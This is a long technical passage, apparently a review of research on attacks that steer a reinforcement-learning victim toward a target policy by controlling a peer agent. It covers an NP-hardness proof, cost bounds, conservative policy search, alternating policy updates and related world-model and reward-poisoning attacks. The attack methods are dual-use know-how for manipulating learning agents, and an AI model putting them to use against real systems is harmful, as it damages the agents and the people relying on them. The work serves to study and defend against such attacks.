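The threshold for x is 1 because a reward of γ now is worth as much as a reward of 1 one step later. (The printed transition table gives the alternative action two destinations from ¬x and the target action none, but the proof requires the arrangement shown here.)

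The high reward is 1 + g and the low reward is −g, with

g = ε · m / ((1 − γ) · γ³).

A value state comes three steps after the start, and each clause occurs with probability 1/m, so a reward there has weight (1 − γ) · γ³/m per clause in the return. Multiplying g by this weight gives exactly ε, the margin the attack needs.

Suppose an attack succeeds. The peer can't select x in one clause and ¬x in another, because v would have to be both above 1 and below 0. Mixing the two rewards doesn't help, since the victim learns from their average. The selected literals can therefore all be set to true together. This satisfies every clause, whatever values the remaining variables take, because the peer has to select at least one literal in each.

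Conversely, any satisfying assignment yields an attack. In each clause state, the peer selects one literal that the assignment makes true. In each value state, the peer gives the high reward if the variable is true and the low reward if it is false. The target policy then leads by at least ε wherever the victim has a choice.

For the two clauses "x or y or z" and "¬x or y or ¬z", with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, g is 0.32 and the rewards in the value states are 1.32 and −0.32. If the peer selects x in the first clause and ¬x in the second and gives each reward half the time, v is 0.5 and the victim deviates in both literal states. If the peer instead selects x in the first clause and y in the second, and gives the high reward for both variables, the attack succeeds with a margin of exactly 0.01.

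The attacker must control the peer's behaviour even in some states that the victim never visits. If the peer selects ¬x, the target action ends the episode and the victim doesn't enter the value state of x. The peer's policy must still give the low reward there, because otherwise the victim would gain by deviating. Any change to the peer's default behaviour in that state counts towards the attack cost, which covers all states, visited or not.

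The environment has only m + 3n + 2 states, so a fast test for whether an attack exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly. So would an efficient method that always found an attack when one existed, regardless of the attack's cost. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The attack problem is still NP-hard because 3-SAT is still NP-complete. The refutation removes only the inference that the worst cases need exponential time.

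The proof depends on the victim never visiting some states. If the victim sometimes reached every literal state whatever the peer did, v would again have to be both above 1 and below 0, and no attack would exist even for satisfiable formulas. The construction therefore doesn't show that the problem is NP-hard in ergodic environments, although the constraints there can still be non-convex. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, and many practical instances may be easy.

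### When the problem is convex

The problem becomes much easier if the peer affects only the victim's rewards, not the transitions. Mohammadi and colleagues also assume that the target policy visits every state. The occupancy measures are then fixed and minimising the attack cost is a convex problem, as in reward poisoning. Unlike poisoned rewards, the peer's action probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1 in each state. These constraints can still rule out every attack, but the attacker can quickly check whether they do.

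The assumption that the target policy visits every state is stronger than convexity requires. With fixed transitions, the peer can't affect which states the target policy visits, so the set of alternatives stays the same and the target policy's lead over each of them is linear in π₁. The hardness comes from the peer's influence over transitions, which lets the peer select literals in the 3-SAT environment.

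A second convex case arises when neither agent affects the transitions. Each state is then a separate one-shot game, played for a fixed share of the time, and the attacker can solve the games one by one. The agents may never visit some states in this case.

In the first case, a linear program finds the largest margin any peer policy can achieve, and an attack exists exactly when this margin is at least ε.

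### Bounds on the cost

Mohammadi and colleagues adapt χ_ε, the amount of value that a non-target action must lose, from the single-agent results. They calculate it under the default policy and set it to zero except in states that the target policy visits whatever the peer does. If an attack exists, then

minimum attack cost ≥ (1 − γ)/2 · max χ₀ / (max |R₂| + γ · max |V|),

where χ₀ is χ with a margin of zero and V is the target policy's value function under the default policy.

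The proof tracks how a change in the peer's policy affects the victim's Q-values. Suppose the action probabilities in any one state change by at most d in total. Then no effective reward changes by more than d · max |R₂|, and the transition probabilities for any one action change by at most d in total. Allowing for later steps, no Q-value changes by more than

d · (max |R₂| + γ · max |V|) / (1 − γ).

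As in the single-agent proof, at least one Q-value must change by half of max χ₀, which puts a lower limit on d.

In the one-shot game with r = 0.7, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0, action a leads no-op by 0.3 under the default policy. The largest reward is 1, so the lower bound is 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15. The true minimum cost is 0.8, and the difference has three sources:

| Change to the calculation | Resulting lower bound |
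|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Include the margin of 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Allow for the fact that moving probability between peer actions changes a reward by at most d/2 here | 0.4 |
| Allow for the fact that the peer can't change the reward for no-op | 0.8 |

The bound also depends on details that don't affect the attack. Adding 9 to every reward leaves the victim's choices unchanged but lowers the bound to 0.015. If the agents repeat the game indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, the minimum cost is still 0.8, but the bound drops to about 0.002. In the 3-SAT environment the bound is zero, even when no attack exists, because the victim has no attractive deviation in the states it always visits.

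The upper bound applies only to the first convex case. Let π₁* be the peer policy that achieves the largest margin, and let χ*(s, a₂) be the amount by which the target policy's lead under π₁* exceeds ε, divided by the neighbour's share of time in s. If the largest margin is at least ε, then

minimum attack cost ≤ 2 · max [χ_ε / (χ* + χ_ε)] · |S|^(1/p),

where |S| is the number of states.

This bound comes from an attack in which the peer follows π₁* with probability β and its default policy otherwise. Because the transitions are fixed, each lead is linear in β, and the ratio in brackets is the value of β at which the lead reaches ε. The attacker sets β to the largest of these ratios. The factor of 2 appears because two policies can differ by at most 2 in any one state.

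In the one-shot game, χ_ε = 0.4 for action a. The peer's best policy, a fair coin, gives no-op a lead of 0.2, so χ* = 0.1, β = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the upper bound is 1.6. The peer that results from the mixture plays a with probability 0.6, which is the minimum-cost attack and has a true cost of 0.8. The bound is twice the true cost because it assumes that π₁* and the default policy have no actions in common, whereas the fair-coin policy still plays a with probability 0.5.

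The two bounds respond differently to the margin:

| Margin ε | Lower bound | Minimum attack cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |

The lower bound stays the same because it does not depend on the margin. The upper bound follows the true cost here, but at ε = 0.2 it reaches 2, which is uninformative because no peer policy in a one-state game can have a higher cost.

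In larger environments, the upper bound can be much too high because it applies the same β in every state. Suppose only one of 100 states needs a change, and that state requires β = 0.8. With p = 1, the bound is 2 · 0.8 · 100 = 160. For environments where neither agent affects the transitions, Mohammadi and colleagues derive a tighter bound by choosing β separately for each state, which gives 1.6 in this example.

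## How does the model-based method find an attack?

The attacker needs a policy for the peer, which the bounds on the attack cost don't provide. When the peer affects only the victim's rewards, a convex solver can find this policy directly. For the general case, Mohammadi and colleagues propose conservative policy search, which replaces the hard problem with a sequence of convex ones, each allowing only a small change to the peer's policy. The method is model-based because the attacker knows the environment's full reward function and transition probabilities and calculates with them.

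Conservative policy search only compares the target policy with its neighbours. The victim's best response never appears in its calculations, so the method doesn't need the derivative of that response with respect to the attack. Following the gradient of the bi-level objective would require this derivative, and *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* points out that finding it involves solving linear systems and taking computationally intensive second derivatives.

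### One iteration at a time

If the search holds the occupancy measures at their current values, the constraints become linear in the peer's policy π₁. It starts from some peer policy and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the occupancy measures of the target policy and of each neighbour under the current peer policy.
2. Use them to calculate the true margin, which is the target policy's smallest lead over any neighbour.
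3. Freeze the occupancy measures and solve a convex problem for a new peer policy, in which no action probability may change by more than a small step δ.
4. Go back to the first step with the new policy, unless it is the same as the old one or the iterations have run out.

At the end, the search looks through all the peer policies it has produced, discards those with a true margin below ε, and returns the one with the lowest attack cost. (The printed pseudo-code defines the true margin as the smallest number that satisfies the inequalities. It has to be the largest, since any sufficiently negative number satisfies them.)

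The search uses the frozen occupancy measures only to propose the next policy. It checks each proposal with the correct occupancy measures, so any policy it returns is a successful attack.

The step limit keeps the frozen values close to the correct ones. Mohammadi and colleagues took the idea from conservative policy iteration, a method that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 for training a single agent. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that similar policies lead to similar distributions over states, so estimates made under one policy remain useful for the other. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms, are also based on limiting policy changes.

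A short calculation gives the size of the error. If the peer's action probabilities change by at most d in total in any state, the victim's occupancy measure changes by at most

γ · d / (1 − γ)

in total. With two peer actions, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, d is at most 0.02 and the occupancy measure changes by at most 0.18, where the largest possible difference between two occupancy measures is 2. With ten peer actions, d can reach 0.1 and the limit rises to 0.9. These are worst cases, but they show that the same δ can be cautious in one environment and fairly bold in another.

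### The relaxed problem

Even with frozen occupancy measures, a hard constraint would cause trouble. At the start of the search the target policy usually trails some neighbour, and no policy within one small step may be able to give it a lead of ε. The convex problem would then have no solution and the search could not begin. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore turn the margin into a variable, ε′, and

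minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰) − λ · min{ε′, (1 + η) · ε}

over π₁ and ε′, subject to

1. ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(neighbour) + ε′ for every neighbour,
2. |π₁(s, a₁) − π₁ᵗ(s, a₁)| ≤ δ for every state s and peer action a₁.

Here π₁ᵗ is the current peer policy, π₁⁰ the default policy, and ρ̂ the victim's return calculated with the frozen occupancy measures.

This problem always has a solution because ε′ may be negative, so the attacker can leave the peer's policy unchanged and set ε′ to the current margin. The original problem has no solution if no peer policy achieves the margin ε.

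The weight λ sets how much attack cost is acceptable for each unit of margin. The min{} term caps the margin that the objective rewards, so once the target policy is far enough ahead, a costlier attack brings no further benefit. The safety offset η places this cap slightly above ε, in case the true margin is smaller than the frozen calculation predicts. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the cap is 0.11. The cap preserves convexity because the minimum of two linear functions is concave and the objective subtracts it.

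### A run on the one-shot game

Take the one-shot game with r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1 again, and set δ = 0.01, λ = 20 and η = 0.1. The search starts at the default policy, where the peer plays a with probability q = 1. As long as q is above 0.59, no-op leads a by 0.7 − q and the objective is

2(1 − q) − 20 · (0.7 − q) = 18q − 12.

A lower q gives a lower objective, so every step reduces q by the full 0.01.

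| Step | q | Lead of no-op | Attack cost | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.29 | 0.02 | 5.82 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 39 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.78 | −1.02 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 41 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.82 | −1.38 |

At q = 0.59 the lead reaches the cap. Lowering q to 0.58 would add 0.02 to the cost without increasing the capped margin, so the next solution is again 0.59 and the search stops. Of the policies it found, those at q = 0.6 and q = 0.59 meet the required margin. The search returns q = 0.6, which has the lower cost and is the minimum-cost attack.

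The search reaches the optimum exactly because 0.4 is a whole number of steps. With δ = 0.03, the last policies would be 0.61 and 0.59, and the search would return 0.59 at a cost of 0.82. With δ = 1, it would reach 0.59 in one step and return the same result. Large steps do little harm in this game because it has only one state, so there is no occupancy measure to get wrong.

The earlier weighted programme, with its penalty for the victim's preference, stopped at the tie at q = 0.7 however large λ was. This search continues past the tie because its objective rewards a positive lead, up to the cap. Both have the same threshold for λ, however. Each unit of margin adds 2 to the attack cost, so when λ is below 2 the search stays at the default policy and finds no attack, even though one exists.

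That threshold depends on the environment. Suppose the victim plays ten copies of the game, each for a tenth of the time, and the attacker counts the total change (p = 1). A lead of 0.1 within one copy is then a lead of only 0.01 in the victim's return. The margin is the smallest lead over any neighbour, so it grows only if the peer changes its behaviour in all ten copies. Each unit of margin therefore requires a total change of 200, and a search with λ = 20 would not leave its starting point, even though an attack exists for ε = 0.01, with q = 0.6 in every copy and a total change of 8. An attacker would have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

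When r = 0.55, no attack exists. The search moves to q = 0.5, where the lead peaks at 0.05, and stops without finding an attack, even though it solved a convex problem at every step.

### What the frozen problem leaves out

Mohammadi and colleagues define the estimate ρ̂ as the product of the frozen occupancy measures and immediate rewards. Within a single step, ρ̂ therefore omits the peer's influence on which states follow.

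In a variant of the corridor example, the victim's target action leads to a junction where the peer chooses one of two corridors, the first worth 1 to the victim and the second worth 0. The alternative action is worth 0.7, and discounting is negligible. By default the peer picks each corridor half the time, so the target action is worth 0.5. If the peer chose the first corridor with probability 0.8, the target action would be worth 0.8, which is 0.1 more than the alternative, so an attack exists. But the peer's choice at the junction has no immediate reward, and the frozen occupancy measures assign half the time to each corridor whatever the new policy is. In the convex problem, changing the peer's choice therefore brings a penalty and no gain, so the search stops after one iteration.

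The search can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose that choosing the second corridor also gives the victim an immediate reward of 0.2. For a step of 0.01 towards that corridor, the frozen problem predicts a gain of 0.002, but the true value of the target action falls by 0.008. With a large enough λ, the search takes this step, recalculates the occupancy measures, and steps the same way again. A smaller δ doesn't help, because the predicted gain and the error shrink together.

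Conservative policy iteration avoids this problem by judging a new policy by the old policy's Q-values, which include later rewards. The same correction would work here. If Q-values for each pair of peer and victim actions replaced the immediate rewards, the constraints would still be linear in π₁, and for small steps the remaining error would shrink with the square of δ. Mohammadi and colleagues state the identity this requires, but use it only in their proofs.

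The search can still do well when the peer affects both rewards and transitions and the two effects favour the same change, or when the effect on rewards dominates. In both tasks that Mohammadi and colleagues used for testing, the peer's action affects the victim's immediate reward.

### When the target policy leaves states unvisited

The search described so far assumes an ergodic environment. In other environments, it has to compare the target policy with the strengthened neighbours, which act optimally in states the target policy never visits. The optimal actions there depend on the peer's policy, so the general version solves a planning problem for each neighbour at every iteration before holding anything fixed. It then makes a second approximation by also holding the neighbours' behaviour fixed during the step, although a change in the peer's policy could make a different action optimal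 in the unvisited states.

The set of visited states could also change between iterations, which would change the list of inequalities. Mohammadi and colleagues prevent this in their experiments by considering only peer policies that give every action a positive probability. The target policy then visits the same states throughout, so the search needs to identify them only once.

Requiring the peer to play every action occasionally is convenient, but it excludes some attacks, because such a peer cannot keep the victim out of a state that one of those actions leads to. In the 3-SAT environment, for example, the peer would select each literal some of the time, including x in one clause and ¬x in another. If a formula contains both, no attack would remain, even if the formula is satisfiable.

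### The two test tasks

The first task, Navigation, extends the nine-state environment of Rakhsha and colleagues to two agents, who each choose left or right in every state. The victim receives 5 if the choices match and −5 if they don't, plus a bonus of 5 in three of the states and 50 in a fourth. In most states, matching choices move the agents in the chosen direction with probability 0.9, while a mismatch sends them to a random state. Just before the state with the large bonus, however, the peer alone decides whether they head there, and just after it, the victim alone decides whether they go round again. The peer always plays left by default, and the target policy is to play right everywhere. The environment is ergodic.

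If only the rewards for matching counted, the peer would have to play right more than half the time in each state, a change of more than 1 per state and more than 9 in total. This total is only a rough guide because the bonuses and later movements shift it.

The second task is Inventory, adapted from a textbook problem. The victim manages a warehouse that holds between 0 and 9 items and decides how many to buy. The attacker controls the demand, which is also between 0 and 9 and by default is equally likely to take each value. The discount factor is 0.9. Each item sold earns 10, an order to the supplier costs 4 plus 2 per item, and the victim also pays to hold stock. If demand exceeds stock, the victim rejects the order and sells nothing. The target policy is to restock to seven items and never go above that.

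Under the default demand, stocking an eighth item lets the victim fill orders for eight, which arrive a tenth of the time and bring in 80, so expected revenue rises by 8 per step before the extra costs. The attacker has to shift demand so that stocking the eighth item is no longer profitable. The environment is not ergodic, because under the target policy the stock never returns to eight or nine once it falls to seven or below.

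Mohammadi and colleagues compared conservative policy search with three alternatives:

- a naive policy, in which the peer always plays right in Navigation and always demands seven items in Inventory;
- a search that ignores the attack cost and only tries to reach the margin;
- a search with δ = 1, which removes the step limit, since no probability can change by more than 1.

The main method used the settings from the one-shot example, λ = 20, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1. Each of the two alternative searches removes one component of the method, which tests whether that component matters. None of the comparisons shows how close the search comes to the lowest possible cost.

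### Careless victims and partial control

The experiments vary two things. One is the victim's sub-optimality, which the margin ε has to cover. The other is the attacker's influence over the peer, ι, a number between 0 and 1. Instead of the attacker's policy π₁, the peer follows the mixture

(1 − ι) · π₁⁰ + ι · π₁,

so that at ι = 0.8 its action comes from the default policy a fifth of the time.

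In the one-shot game, the effect of ι is easy to calculate. The victim has to face a peer that plays a with probability 0.6. Since the default always plays a, the attacker's own policy must play it with probability 1 − 0.4/ι. The cost of that policy is 0.8/ι:

| Influence ι | Attacker's probability of a | Cost of the attacker's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
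| 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

Below 0.4 there is no attack, because the attacker has to exaggerate to make up for the share of the time it does not control, and there is a limit to how much it can exaggerate. The peer's actual behaviour is the same in every row, so a defender watching the peer would notice no difference.

The ranges in the experiments were as follows. While one quantity varied, the other stayed at its standard value.

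| Task | Range of ε | Standard ε | Range of ι | Standard ι |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.01–0.09 | 0.05 | 0.8–1 | 1 |
| Inventory | 0.1–0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6–1 | 1 |

Forcing the target policy became harder as ε rose and as ι fell, as in the one-shot game. Conservative policy search could find attacks with considerably lower cost than either the search that ignores the cost of gaining margin or the search without a step limit.

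Mohammadi and colleagues report the costs only as plots, so the savings cannot be stated exactly. The cost axes are marked from 10 to 16 for Navigation and from 5 to 17 for Inventory, with a separate level for runs that found no attack. The paper does not give the exponent p used in these runs, but p must be close to 1 for the cost to reach 10 in a nine-state environment, since at p = 2 it could not exceed 6. At p = 1, the naive policy costs 18 in both tasks, from a change of 2 in each of Navigation's nine states and 1.8 in each of Inventory's ten.

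The plots have no error bars because the method involves no randomness, so repeating a run would give the same result. Each task has only one target policy, one default policy and one environment, so the results don't show how the method would perform with others.

### Tuning and run time

Mohammadi and colleagues also tried λ = 5 and λ = 75 with the small step, and steps of 0.1 and 1 with λ = 20. Both λ and the step size affected whether the search found an attack. In Inventory, the larger steps made the outcome depend critically on ε and ι, and the search without a step limit was similarly unstable. The calculations above suggest that this happens because ten peer actions allow a larger total change per step than two, and because the neighbours' best behaviour can also change during a step in a non-ergodic environment. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend searching over λ and δ as well, which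 multiplies the run time by the number of combinations.

That is practical at this size. On a laptop, one iteration took about 0.04 seconds in Navigation and 0.44 seconds in Inventory. A full run of 200 iterations took about 8 seconds in Navigation and a minute and a half in Inventory. With a step of δ = 0.01, 200 iterations are enough to move any probability from 0 to 1 and back. A step of 0.001 would be safer but could move a probability by only 0.2 over the same number of iterations.

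For comparison, Rakhsha and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds to compute a reward attack on a chain of ten states and 20.5 seconds for an unrestricted attack on both rewards and transitions. Their machine may have been faster or slower, but attacking through a peer is clearly closer to the unrestricted attack than to the reward attack.

The search would need much more computation in larger environments. Navigation has nine neighbours to check and Inventory has at most 45. An environment with 1,000 states and ten victim actions would have 9,000, and at every iteration the search would have to solve a system of 1,000 equations for each neighbour's occupancy measure. The method also needs a table of states, so it does not apply directly to an agent that learns from images or continuous measurements.

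### Failed searches and missing knowledge

When the search returns nothing, the attacker can't conclude that no attack exists. The search might have failed because λ was too low, a step was too large, the frozen problem left out an influence on transitions, or no attack can produce the target policy. Better engineering could remove some of these causes but not all, because the problem is NP-hard. A successful search doesn't prove that its attack is optimal, except in special cases such as the one-shot game, where one can calculate the optimum separately.

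*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) takes a different model-based route to a related problem.

The leader in that work maximises its own reward instead of forcing a target policy, and its behaviour may depend on the history of play. The method finds the leader's best rule one stage at a time by solving a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programmes can represent the follower's choice between actions exactly, but solving them can take exponential time in the worst case.

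Conservative policy search also requires the attacker to know the victim's rewards, the transition probabilities for every combination of actions, and the victim's ε. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest using a cautious estimate of ε, which is safe but raises the attack cost and can make a possible attack appear impossible. Errors in the rewards or transition probabilities are more serious because the search would check candidate policies against the wrong environment, and a policy that passed might fail against the real victim.

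Some of this knowledge can come from observation. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), a leader watches a follower, infers rewards that would explain its behaviour, and uses them to predict its next response. The experiments include both known and unknown dynamics. Again, the leader pursues its own return rather than a target policy.

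## How can an attack be found without a model of the environment?

Conservative policy search works only if the attacker can list every state and knows every transition probability. An attacker without this knowledge can learn much as the victim does, by trying a change, observing the result and adjusting. The attacker can do this in a simulator with a stand-in for the victim, or during the victim's own training.

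### Alternating policy updates

Mohammadi and colleagues take the first route with a method they call alternating policy updates. One neural network, with parameters θ, represents the peer's policy, and another, with parameters φ, represents the policy of a simulated victim. The attacker tries to solve

min_θ max_φ L(π_θ, π₁⁰) − λ · [ρ(π_θ, π†) − ρ(π_θ, π_φ)],

where ρ(π_θ, π_φ) is the victim's return when the peer follows π_θ and the victim follows π_φ. Only the last term depends on φ, so the inner maximisation makes the simulated victim as successful as possible against the current peer. The same problem in bi-level form is to

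minimise L(π_θ, π₁⁰) + λ · [ρ(π_θ, π_φ*) − ρ(π_θ, π†)], subject to φ* ∈ argmax ρ(π_θ, π_φ).

This is the weighted programme discussed earlier, with neural networks in place of tables.

The attack cost L is an imitation loss. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy a demonstrator, which here is the peer's default policy. If the default policy is deterministic, L is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the peer gives to its default action. If it is stochastic, L is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Unlike the norm in the original programme, the cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the peer never takes its default action.

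Each round of training, or epoch, has three steps:

1. Train the simulated victim against the current peer, using the victim's own rewards.
2. Record the peer playing with the simulated victim, and then with the target policy.
3. Adjust the peer's network to raise the target policy's return, lower the simulated victim's return and keep the imitation loss small.

Both networks learn with PPO. This algorithm compares how well each recorded action turned out with what the agent expected, makes the better actions more likely, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. For the peer, the calculation uses the victim's rewards, with opposite signs for the two sets of recordings. (The printed pseudo-code calls the two terms losses, but its signs are right only if they are PPO's objective, which rises with the return.)

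In the third step, the attacker holds the simulated victim fixed, even though a real victim would react to the change. This is valid if the simulated victim is already playing a best response, because a small adjustment to an optimal policy has almost no effect on its return. The attacker can therefore calculate how the victim's best return changes without calculating how its policy changes.

### Why the simulated victim trains longer

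The argument breaks down if the simulated victim falls behind. In the one-shot game with r = 0.7, let the attack cost be 2(1 − q), where q is the probability that the peer plays a. Against a simulated victim that always plays a, the attacker's objective is

2(1 − q) + λ(q − 0.7).

For λ above 2, this keeps falling as q falls, until q = 0. But a real victim facing a peer that always plays b would play b too, and the attack would fail.

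If the simulated victim retrains often enough, it switches to no-op once q drops below 0.7. The bracketed term is then zero and only the attack cost remains, so the attacker raises q again. The search hovers around 0.7, and stays closer to it if the attacker takes small steps between long rounds of victim training. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore give the simulated victim about five times as much training per epoch as the attacker.

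At q = 0.7 the tie is exact, as explained earlier, and the cross-entropy cost also leads to q = 0.7 for any λ above about 1.43. The target policy is one of the policies the victim could choose, so its return can at most equal that of an exact best response. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the gap between the two returns as the counterpart of ε′ in conservative policy search, but only ε′ can reward the target policy for being ahead.

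In practice, the attacker's final q will be slightly above or below 0.7. A newly trained victim would learn a if q is above 0.7 and no-op if it is below. One remedy would be to give the simulated victim a bonus of ε for any action other than the target action. With ε = 0.1, playing a would earn q + 0.1, the bracketed term would reach zero only at q = 0.6, and any λ above 2 would give the minimum-cost attack. The printed algorithm lists ε among its inputs but never uses it.

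### The Push experiments

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method in two environments with continuous states, where the victim's reward increases as it gets closer to a goal.

In 1D Push, both agents move along a line 5 units long, with the goal 3 units from the left end. The victim starts to the left of the goal and the peer to the right, and neither can pass through the other. The victim's reward is the negative square of its distance from the goal. By default, the peer moves to the goal and stays there. The target policy is to stop between 2.25 and 2.75, just short of the goal. The appendix gives the target policy's directions in reverse, which would move the victim away from this zone. The peer can block the victim by moving past the goal to the victim's side.

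In 2D Push, the agents move in a plane, where blocking is difficult, so the victim instead loses 20 at every step it spends within about 0.7 units of the peer. With the peer at the goal, the victim does best just outside that radius, where it loses only about 0.5 per step. The target policy is to stand about 3 units from the goal, where the victim loses 9 per step. A stationary peer can't make that the best choice because its penalty zone is too small to cover every better position, so the peer has to respond to the victim's movements.

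For each value of λ, the researchers trained five attackers from different random starting points, then trained five new victims against each attacker. They measured the attack cost as the average difference between the peer's action probabilities and its default ones, and success as the average difference between the victim's action probabilities and the target policy's. Both averages cover the states the agents visited. These measures show how close the victim came to the target behaviour, but not whether the target policy was best by any margin.

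The comparisons included two simple attackers, one that acted at random and one that followed a fixed rule. The rule was to go to the target position in 1D Push and to stay equally far from the victim and the goal in 2D Push. For larger values of λ, alternating policy updates had lower costs and more success than these baselines, except that the fixed rule had a comparable cost in 1D Push.

Three further comparisons each removed part of the method:

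- **A random simulated victim that never learns.** The full method was more successful in 1D Push but about equally successful in 2D Push.
- **Equal training for attacker and simulated victim.** The full method had a lower cost in 2D Push and a similar one in 1D Push.
- **No imitation loss.** Mohammadi and colleagues report no clear difference in cost from the full method.

The paper concludes that all three parts matter, and the full method matched the target policy better than most of these variants when λ was large enough. But the evidence for the individual parts is uneven. The imitation loss is meant to reduce the attack cost, but removing it had no clear effect on that cost.

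The test of equal training also changed two things at once, because that variant skipped the simulated victim's initial training. According to the appendix, the simulated victim trained for 750,000 steps in the full 1D method and 50,000 in the equal-training variant. The variant may have done worse simply because its simulated victim had trained so little. (The main text gives the initial training as 10,000 steps instead of 500,000, which would reduce the first total to 260,000.)

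The success of the random simulated victim in 2D Push is harder to explain. In the one-shot game, a victim that chooses among its three actions at random earns (1 + r)/3 whatever the peer does, so the attacker would learn nothing from it. In 2D Push, the peer behaviour that makes the target policy outperform random movement may happen to be much the same as the behaviour that makes it outperform a skilled victim.

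Two other results in 2D Push support the method. Small errors in each state can add up to very different behaviour over time, so the researchers measured the victim's average distance from the goal. At larger values of λ, this distance was almost the same as under the target policy. When they increased the penalty for being near the peer, which gives the peer more influence over the victim's return, the attack succeeded more often and at a lower cost.

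In Inventory, the warehouse task used to test conservative policy search, alternating policy updates brought the victim much closer to the target policy than the baselines did. In Navigation, the methods did not differ significantly. Training one attacker for Navigation took about 37 minutes on a server with a GPU, compared with about 8 seconds for a full run of conservative policy search on a laptop, so there is little reason to do without an exact model when one is available.

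### Predicting the victim's response

Alternating policy updates can hold the simulated victim fixed because the attacker's objective depends on the victim's best return and not directly on its policy. If the attacker cares about something else, such as how often the victim takes a certain action or how well it will do in the original environment, the attacker needs to know how the victim's policy responds to the attack.

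Let x be what the attacker controls, y*(x) the victim's learned parameters, and F(x, y) the attacker's objective. The chain rule gives

dF/dx = ∂F/∂x + (dy*/dx)ᵀ · ∂F/∂y.

This total derivative is the hypergradient. The difficult part is dy*/dx, the victim's response. If the victim minimises a function g(x, y), then ∂g/∂y is zero at the minimum and must remain zero as x changes, so

dy*/dx = −[∂²g/∂y²]⁻¹ · ∂²g/∂y∂x.

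For a victim with n parameters, the matrix to invert has n² entries, or 100 million for a small network with 10,000 parameters. The attacker can avoid storing the matrix, but must still solve a system of equations with second derivatives at every step of the attack. In reinforcement learning, the attacker must also estimate those derivatives from random runs.

The victim's response must also be smooth. In the one-shot game, the best response is action a for any q above 0.7, so its derivative at the default policy is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change q. The derivative becomes useful if the victim chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(return/τ), where τ controls how random its choices are. With τ = 0.1, a victim facing the default policy plays no-op with a probability of about 4.7%, and lowering q by 0.01 raises that probability by about 0.45 percentage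 points. At q = 0.7, the same change raises it by 2.4 points.

Value-function methods avoid second derivatives. They treat the victim's policy as a further variable and add a constraint that it must be a best response. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* uses this approach against agents that plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Let ψ be the parameters of the poisoned world model, θ the agent's policy, and J(ψ, θ) the return that the model predicts for that policy. The constraint is

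max_θ′ J(ψ, θ′) − J(ψ, θ) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side can't be negative, so the constraint holds only if θ is an optimal policy in the poisoned model. In alternating policy updates, the bracketed term is the same kind of gap, with the target policy in place of θ.

The attacker estimates the best return by improving the policy for a few steps. It then changes ψ and θ together, in a direction that serves its objective while closing the gap. First derivatives are enough because the attacker needs to know only how the best return changes.

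The attacker also has to know how the return depends on the world model. The paper proves that

∇_ψ J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · (Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)) · ∇_ψ log P_ψ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ].

Making a transition more likely changes the return in proportion to the reward it brings and the value of the state it leads to. The formula resembles the standard one for improving a policy, but uses transition probabilities in place of action probabilities.

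This first stage produces a harmful world model, which the attacker can't install directly. In the second stage, the attacker alters some of the recorded next states in the victim's training data so that training moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. The main experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks. The victim had learned from a million clean transitions and was then trained on 5,000 more, of which the attacker could alter up to 10%.

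The attack reduced the average return by between 4% and 25%, depending on the task. Much of the first stage's effect was lost in the second. In a simulated humanoid walking task, the return was 868 without an attack, 775 with poisoned data, and 307 when the researchers installed the harmful model directly. In two of the 12 tasks, random perturbations did more damage than the optimised attack.

The method has no target policy, and the theorem about the gradient doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. The two stages are also separate, so the first may yield a harmful model that the second can't reproduce by altering data.

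### Penalty methods and unknown transitions

An attacker who can change rewards doesn't need to simulate the victim at all. Ma and colleagues showed that the attacker can choose a table of Q-values that favours the target policy and then calculate the rewards that produce it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, extend this idea to neural networks and an unknown environment. If Δ(s, a) is the change to a reward, Q̄ the attacker's chosen Q-values and κ the weight of the penalty, their attacker tries to

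minimise ½ · Σ Δ(s, a)² + (κ/2) · Σ max{0, Q̄(s, a) + ε − Q̄(s, π†(s))}²,

subject to Q̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + Δ(s, a) + γ · E[Q̄(s′, π†(s′))].

The first sum is the attack cost. The second penalises every non-target action whose Q-value comes within ε of the target action's. Unlike alternating policy updates, this objective rewards a margin.

With a finite κ, however, the attacker accepts a margin smaller than ε to save on cost. In the two-state example, where staying earns 1, moving earns 0 and the target policy is to move, the best solution has a margin of

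(2κε − 1)/(2κ + 1).

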